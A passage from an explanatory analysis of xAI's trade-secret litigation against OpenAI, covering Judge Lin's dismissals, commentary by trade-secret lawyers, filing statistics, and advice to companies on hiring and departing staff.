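| xAI v. St. Clair, Texas | Breach of terms of service | No ruling reported | Pending |

### Is this a losing run?

Musk and his companies lost more than they won in these cases, but the losses involved mostly different legal questions. The Oakland verdict depended on a deadline, and Lin's ruling depended on what a complaint has to contain. Bernal and Frank were only deciding whether to block a law before trial, and a plaintiff who loses at that stage can still win the case. An appeals court could reverse any one of these rulings without affecting the others.

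The Twitter verdict is also the only one of Musk's losses in which a judge or jury decided whether the alleged misconduct took place. Musk was the defendant in that case, so the loss is not evidence that he brings weak lawsuits.

These cases may show a pattern in how Musk's side prepares its lawsuits. Jurors in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and Frank said the same of xAI in Minnesota. Lin thought xAI had sued OpenAI before investigating properly, and Bernal wanted more detail about the secrets. These faults were avoidable, and they lend some support to the suspicion that Musk's companies sue first and work out the details later. But there are only four cases, and the Eighth Circuit sided with xAI despite the delay.

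We can't infer much about xAI's appeal against OpenAI from these cases, because the judges will look at the March complaint and not at the plaintiff's record. The number of losses also means little without the number of lawsuits filed, since someone who files many lawsuits will also lose more of them.

### OpenAI's charge of harassment

OpenAI called the case "yet another front in Mr. Musk's ongoing campaign of harassment" after the February dismissal and again on the day of Lin's June ruling. Neither xAI nor its lawyers immediately responded to Reuters in June, and news reports include no direct reply from Musk. The closest his side has come to a reply is arguing in court that OpenAI betrayed the charity he helped to found and that Lin wrongly denied xAI the chance to prove its secrets were stolen.

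The charge has some basis. Musk and his companies have sued OpenAI three times, over its corporate structure, its hiring and its partnership with Apple. OpenAI has to pay lawyers to defend each suit, while Musk, the richest person in the world, can afford to lose all three.

But the nonprofit suit reached a jury, which usually happens only if the judge thinks jurors could reasonably find for the plaintiff. xAI also had a business reason to resent OpenAI's recruiting. All 11 of its original co-founders had left by June, though not necessarily for OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers mocked xAI in a court filing for "hemorrhaging talent". A company losing so many people might sue to frighten its remaining staff, but it is also more likely than most to have had trade secrets taken.

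Breyer accepted a similar accusation about another Musk company in 2024, when he dismissed X Corp.'s suit over the hate-speech research and wrote that the case was about punishing the defendants for their speech. That suit involved a different plaintiff and a different grievance, so the ruling doesn't show why xAI sued OpenAI. No court has yet made such a finding about Musk's suits against OpenAI, but Lin could decide whether xAI sued in bad faith when ruling on the motion for legal fees.

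## How lawyers and companies read the ruling

Most of the detailed legal commentary on xAI's defeat comes from Sarah Tishler, and her emphasis has changed. In February 2026 she suggested that AI companies would welcome Lin's first dismissal. In March she wrote that the dismissal would surprise nobody who handles trade-secret cases in California. In July, after the second dismissal, she focused on what was missing from xAI's complaint. These views could all be right, but they lead to different predictions. If the rulings were a setback for former employers, fewer of them will probably sue the companies that hire their staff, but if xAI simply had too few facts, they will probably keep suing and prepare better.

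### A setback for former employers?

On 25 February, the day after the first dismissal, Tishler told Ars Technica that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and "even downloaded files" were not enough on their own. Beck Reed Riden reproduces her comments.

Wrongful acquisition is enough under the DTSA, so Tishler went too far when she also told Ars that a plaintiff has to show that the competitor received the stolen information and used it. A recruiting manager who took her comment literally might think that stolen files pose no legal risk as long as nobody opens them.

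Courts in Lin's district had already dismissed similar claims in *Arthur J. Gallagher* and *Alert Enterprise*, so the word "setback" also wrongly implies that former employers had been doing better there before the February ruling. That ruling mostly showed that a rich plaintiff with logs of the copying could lose in the same way.

The June ruling is more plausibly a setback. The Next Web wrote that day that it had implications beyond the dispute, because AI companies constantly interview each other's staff. That was a journalist's reading of the less surprising half of the order, on questions about past work. Tishler wrote at Beck Reed Riden in July that the other half, on passive receipt, had "the longer reach". If other judges adopt that part, former employers whose only evidence is an interview will be worse off.

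### Or nothing new?

In her article of 5 March, Tishler placed the February ruling in the line of California cases that reject inevitable disclosure. The result was easier to call unsurprising after Lin had ruled. In autumn 2025, Tishler had written at Beck Reed Riden that xAI's amended complaint, which Lin later dismissed, substantially expanded its allegations and strengthened its trade-secret claim. These views are consistent, since an improved complaint can still be too weak, but a specialist following the case closely had thought xAI was making progress.

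Her March reading fits well with both the February ruling and what Lin later said about interview questions. It is less convincing on passive receipt, an issue *Silvaco* did not resolve.

### Or just a weak complaint?

Nathan and colleagues, in their guide to trade-secret law, attribute the February dismissal to xAI's failure to plead sufficient facts. OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson had the most to gain from calling the June ruling a landmark, but their *MTO Secures Dismissal of Trade Secret Claims Against OpenAI* (22 June 2026) called the case "closely watched" and made no claim about its effect on the law.

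Tishler's July article supports this reading by comparing xAI's complaint with Apple's. She wrote that Apple's reads as though its drafters had Lin's order open on the desk. They had 25 days to study the order, enough time to adjust the wording. But most of Apple's evidence is older than the order, and Apple's outside lawyer was already writing to OpenAI about former employees in February, so the case does not show that Lin's ruling prompted Apple to look for that evidence. Apple's case still shows that a plaintiff can have the kind of facts that xAI lacked.

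Thin facts best explain why xAI lost. But stronger facts might not be enough for the next plaintiff to win, because Lin's passive-receipt rule would defeat even a plaintiff who could prove exactly what a candidate had disclosed.

### Few critics

No lawyer or scholar outside the case appears to have published a criticism of either ruling by early December 2026. The main objection is still xAI's argument on appeal that Lin has given wrongdoers a roadmap. Tishler came closest to criticism in March, when she observed that courts had not lowered the pleading standard for AI cases even though outsiders can rarely see whether a rival has used stolen code. She meant this as a warning to plaintiffs and did not say that Lin was wrong.

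This silence is only weak evidence that Lin was right. Law reviews often take a year or more to publish an article, and the June order is less than six months old. Practising lawyers may also have little reason to criticise the order, because the same client can both lose engineers to rivals and hire engineers from them.

### What companies did next

Companies are still suing the firms that hire their staff. Apple sued OpenAI within a month of the June ruling. In October 2026, Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported that companies were turning to trade-secret suits against competitors as well as former employees. The lawyers it cites attribute this to fierce competition for AI engineers and the lack of other intellectual-property protection for AI technology.

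A company that cannot use a noncompete and does not want to publish its methods in a patent may sue over trade secrets even if it is unlikely to win. Lawyers who bring such suits have an interest in describing them as powerful.

OpenAI has since countersued Apple over the employee who returned to Apple. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Apple apparently asked him to present OpenAI's plans. If OpenAI proved this, Apple would find it harder to claim that it received the information passively.

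Some former employers may also be able to sue under federal racketeering law, which covers patterns of certain crimes, including trade-secret theft. Hines describes a case in which a federal appeals court revived a racketeering claim against a chief executive accused of systematically poaching rivals' staff and confidential data. xAI also alleged a pattern, but a racketeering claim would not have fixed its case, because Lin saw several departures and no misconduct by OpenAI.

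Other AI suits have faced different problems. In early 2026 AlphaSense sued Daloopa in a New York state court, alleging that two employees had taken secrets behind an AI tool for assessing public companies. According to Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI*, the judge denied a temporary restraining order, and the case was withdrawn after a preliminary-injunction hearing. The defence had argued, among other things, that AlphaSense had not specified its secrets.

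### What the filing counts show

Lex Machina (2026), a court-data company owned by LexisNexis, counted a record of more than 1,500 federal trade-secret suits filed in 2025. Tishler gives the exact figure as 1,552, about 20 percent more than in 2024. Suits in California's federal courts rose much faster, from 120 to 208, according to Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026).

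These figures do not list disputes over hiring between AI companies separately. They also stop at the end of 2025, before either of Lin's rulings, so they cannot show whether the rulings discouraged anyone from suing. Tom Hubert, a lawyer at Jones Walker, said in a Lex Machina webcast that AI trade-secret litigation had "exploded". LexisNexis gives xAI's suit against OpenAI as an example but does not say how many such suits there were.

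A count of AI cases would not settle the matter either, because it would include disputes that had nothing to do with hiring. In one, Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of taking methods she had developed by talking to ChatGPT. A judge in Lin's district dismissed her federal trade-secret claim in January 2026 because she had shared the methods with OpenAI voluntarily.

The AI labs around San Francisco can account for only part of California's 208 suits, because the federal district that includes Los Angeles received 100 of them. The state's other three districts, including Lin's, received the remaining 108.

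Tishler says the evidence is thin for the common view that California has so many trade-secret suits because it bans noncompetes. She cites a 2024 study by Giri, Dang and McKiernan, which found that the apparent link fades once state population is taken into account. She does think employers feel drawn to court when they cannot stop someone from joining a competitor.

Large awards are another possible cause. Hubert pointed to Zest Labs' verdict of more than $200 million against Walmart in May 2025. According to Lex Machina, juries in federal trade-secret cases awarded more than $716 million in actual damages and another $510 million in punitive damages between 2023 and 2025.

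The cases that reached trial took a median of 1,124 days, just over three years, and an AI lab's code could be badly out of date by then. That makes an early injunction or a settlement more attractive. About 65 percent of cases probably settle, but a defendant that expects to win a quick dismissal has little reason to offer a settlement.

### Advice on hiring and departures

Much of the practical advice is older than the rulings or has little to do with them. Before Lin ruled, Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* recommended checks on departing and arriving staff. Foley Hoag's guidance on AI cases does not discuss *xAI v. OpenAI*. Lin's orders are more useful for judging which of the usual measures would affect a claim against the hiring company.

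Many of the advisers also sell these services. Law firms draft the certificates, hire the forensic experts and bring the lawsuits, and LexisNexis sells litigation data and practice guides. Fenwick told AI companies to expect more disputes. That may well be true, but more disputes would also bring the firm business.

| Measure | Who takes it | Part of the claim it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning to candidates | Hiring company | Inducement |
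| Interview rules | Hiring company | Inducement, acquisition and knowledge |
| Checks on arrival | Hiring company | Use and vicarious liability |
| Download monitoring | Former employer | Reasonable secrecy measures, and the employee's own acquisition |
| Exit interview and certificate | Former employer | The employee's breach of duty |
| Early forensic work | Former employer | Use, and inducement if it recovers a recruiter's messages |
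| Demand to preserve evidence | Former employer | Knowledge, and the evidence for everything else |

### For the company that hires

Fenwick advises companies to make new employees certify that they have none of a former employer's trade secrets or confidential information. Employees sign that certificate after their interviews, so a sensible company would also warn candidates in writing, before the first technical interview, not to share such information. The warning is evidence that the company did not want secrets, but it would be much weaker evidence if an interviewer then asked about a rival's unreleased product.

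Lin's June order protects ordinary questions about past work, at least in her court, but it does not specify which questions go too far. A workable rule would let interviewers ask what a candidate built and, in general terms, how he approached a hard problem, but would forbid asking for slides or files from his current job. An interviewer who hears something that sounds confidential should stop the candidate and write down that he did so.

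That note is evidence that the interviewer recognised a secret, which is a drawback, but it also shows that the company refused it. Staying quiet and relying on the passive-receipt rule would be riskier, because only one trial judge has applied the rule to an AI company's interview and her decision is under appeal.

Searching a new hire's devices on arrival presents a similar problem, because a company that finds a rival's code then knows about it and has to isolate it and arrange its return. Some companies may prefer not to search, and the competitor in *Alert Enterprise* won without showing that it had searched. But not searching is a poor defence against vicarious liability, which does not depend on what managers knew. It would be safer to have new hires search their personal drives with a lawyer's help before their first day.

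### For the company that loses staff

Download monitoring helps a former employer prove that it protected its secrets. James Pooley, a trade-secrets lawyer, expects that companies will have to do more to meet that requirement as AI develops. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, he compares this to how hacking raised the standard for cybersecurity, and predicts that the "arms race will continue". Trinidad's case suggests that companies should also monitor what staff paste into chatbots. Foley Hoag notes that many business versions of chatbots promise confidentiality, but a consumer account may not.

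xAI's own monitoring took 17 days to catch Li's upload, by which time he had left. Fenwick recommends having a plan to act on unusual activity, preserve the logs and call in forensic experts quickly. An immediate alert might have let xAI confront Li while he still worked there. It would not have revealed what OpenAI's recruiter knew, so xAI would have had a stronger case against Li and much the same one against OpenAI.

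Exit certificates have the same weakness. Li allegedly signed a false one and the finance executive refused to sign, but neither fact helped xAI against OpenAI. An exit interview could be more useful if the employer also asked what the next company had wanted to see or hear. The employee may refuse to answer, but a specific reply could provide the kind of evidence about the hiring company that xAI never found.

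Lin told xAI that investigation comes before filing, so forensic work before a lawsuit has become more important in her court. Tishler and Foley Hoag advise plaintiffs to look for outward signs of copying, such as a suspiciously fast release, but those signs help show that a competitor used the secrets. To show inducement, a former employer needs the recruiter's messages, which it can usually search for only on its own devices and accounts.

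A demand to preserve evidence can also put the hiring company on notice about missing files if it identifies them. OpenAI says xAI never answered the questions OpenAI's lawyers asked before the suit. If so, xAI may have missed an easy opportunity to give that notice.
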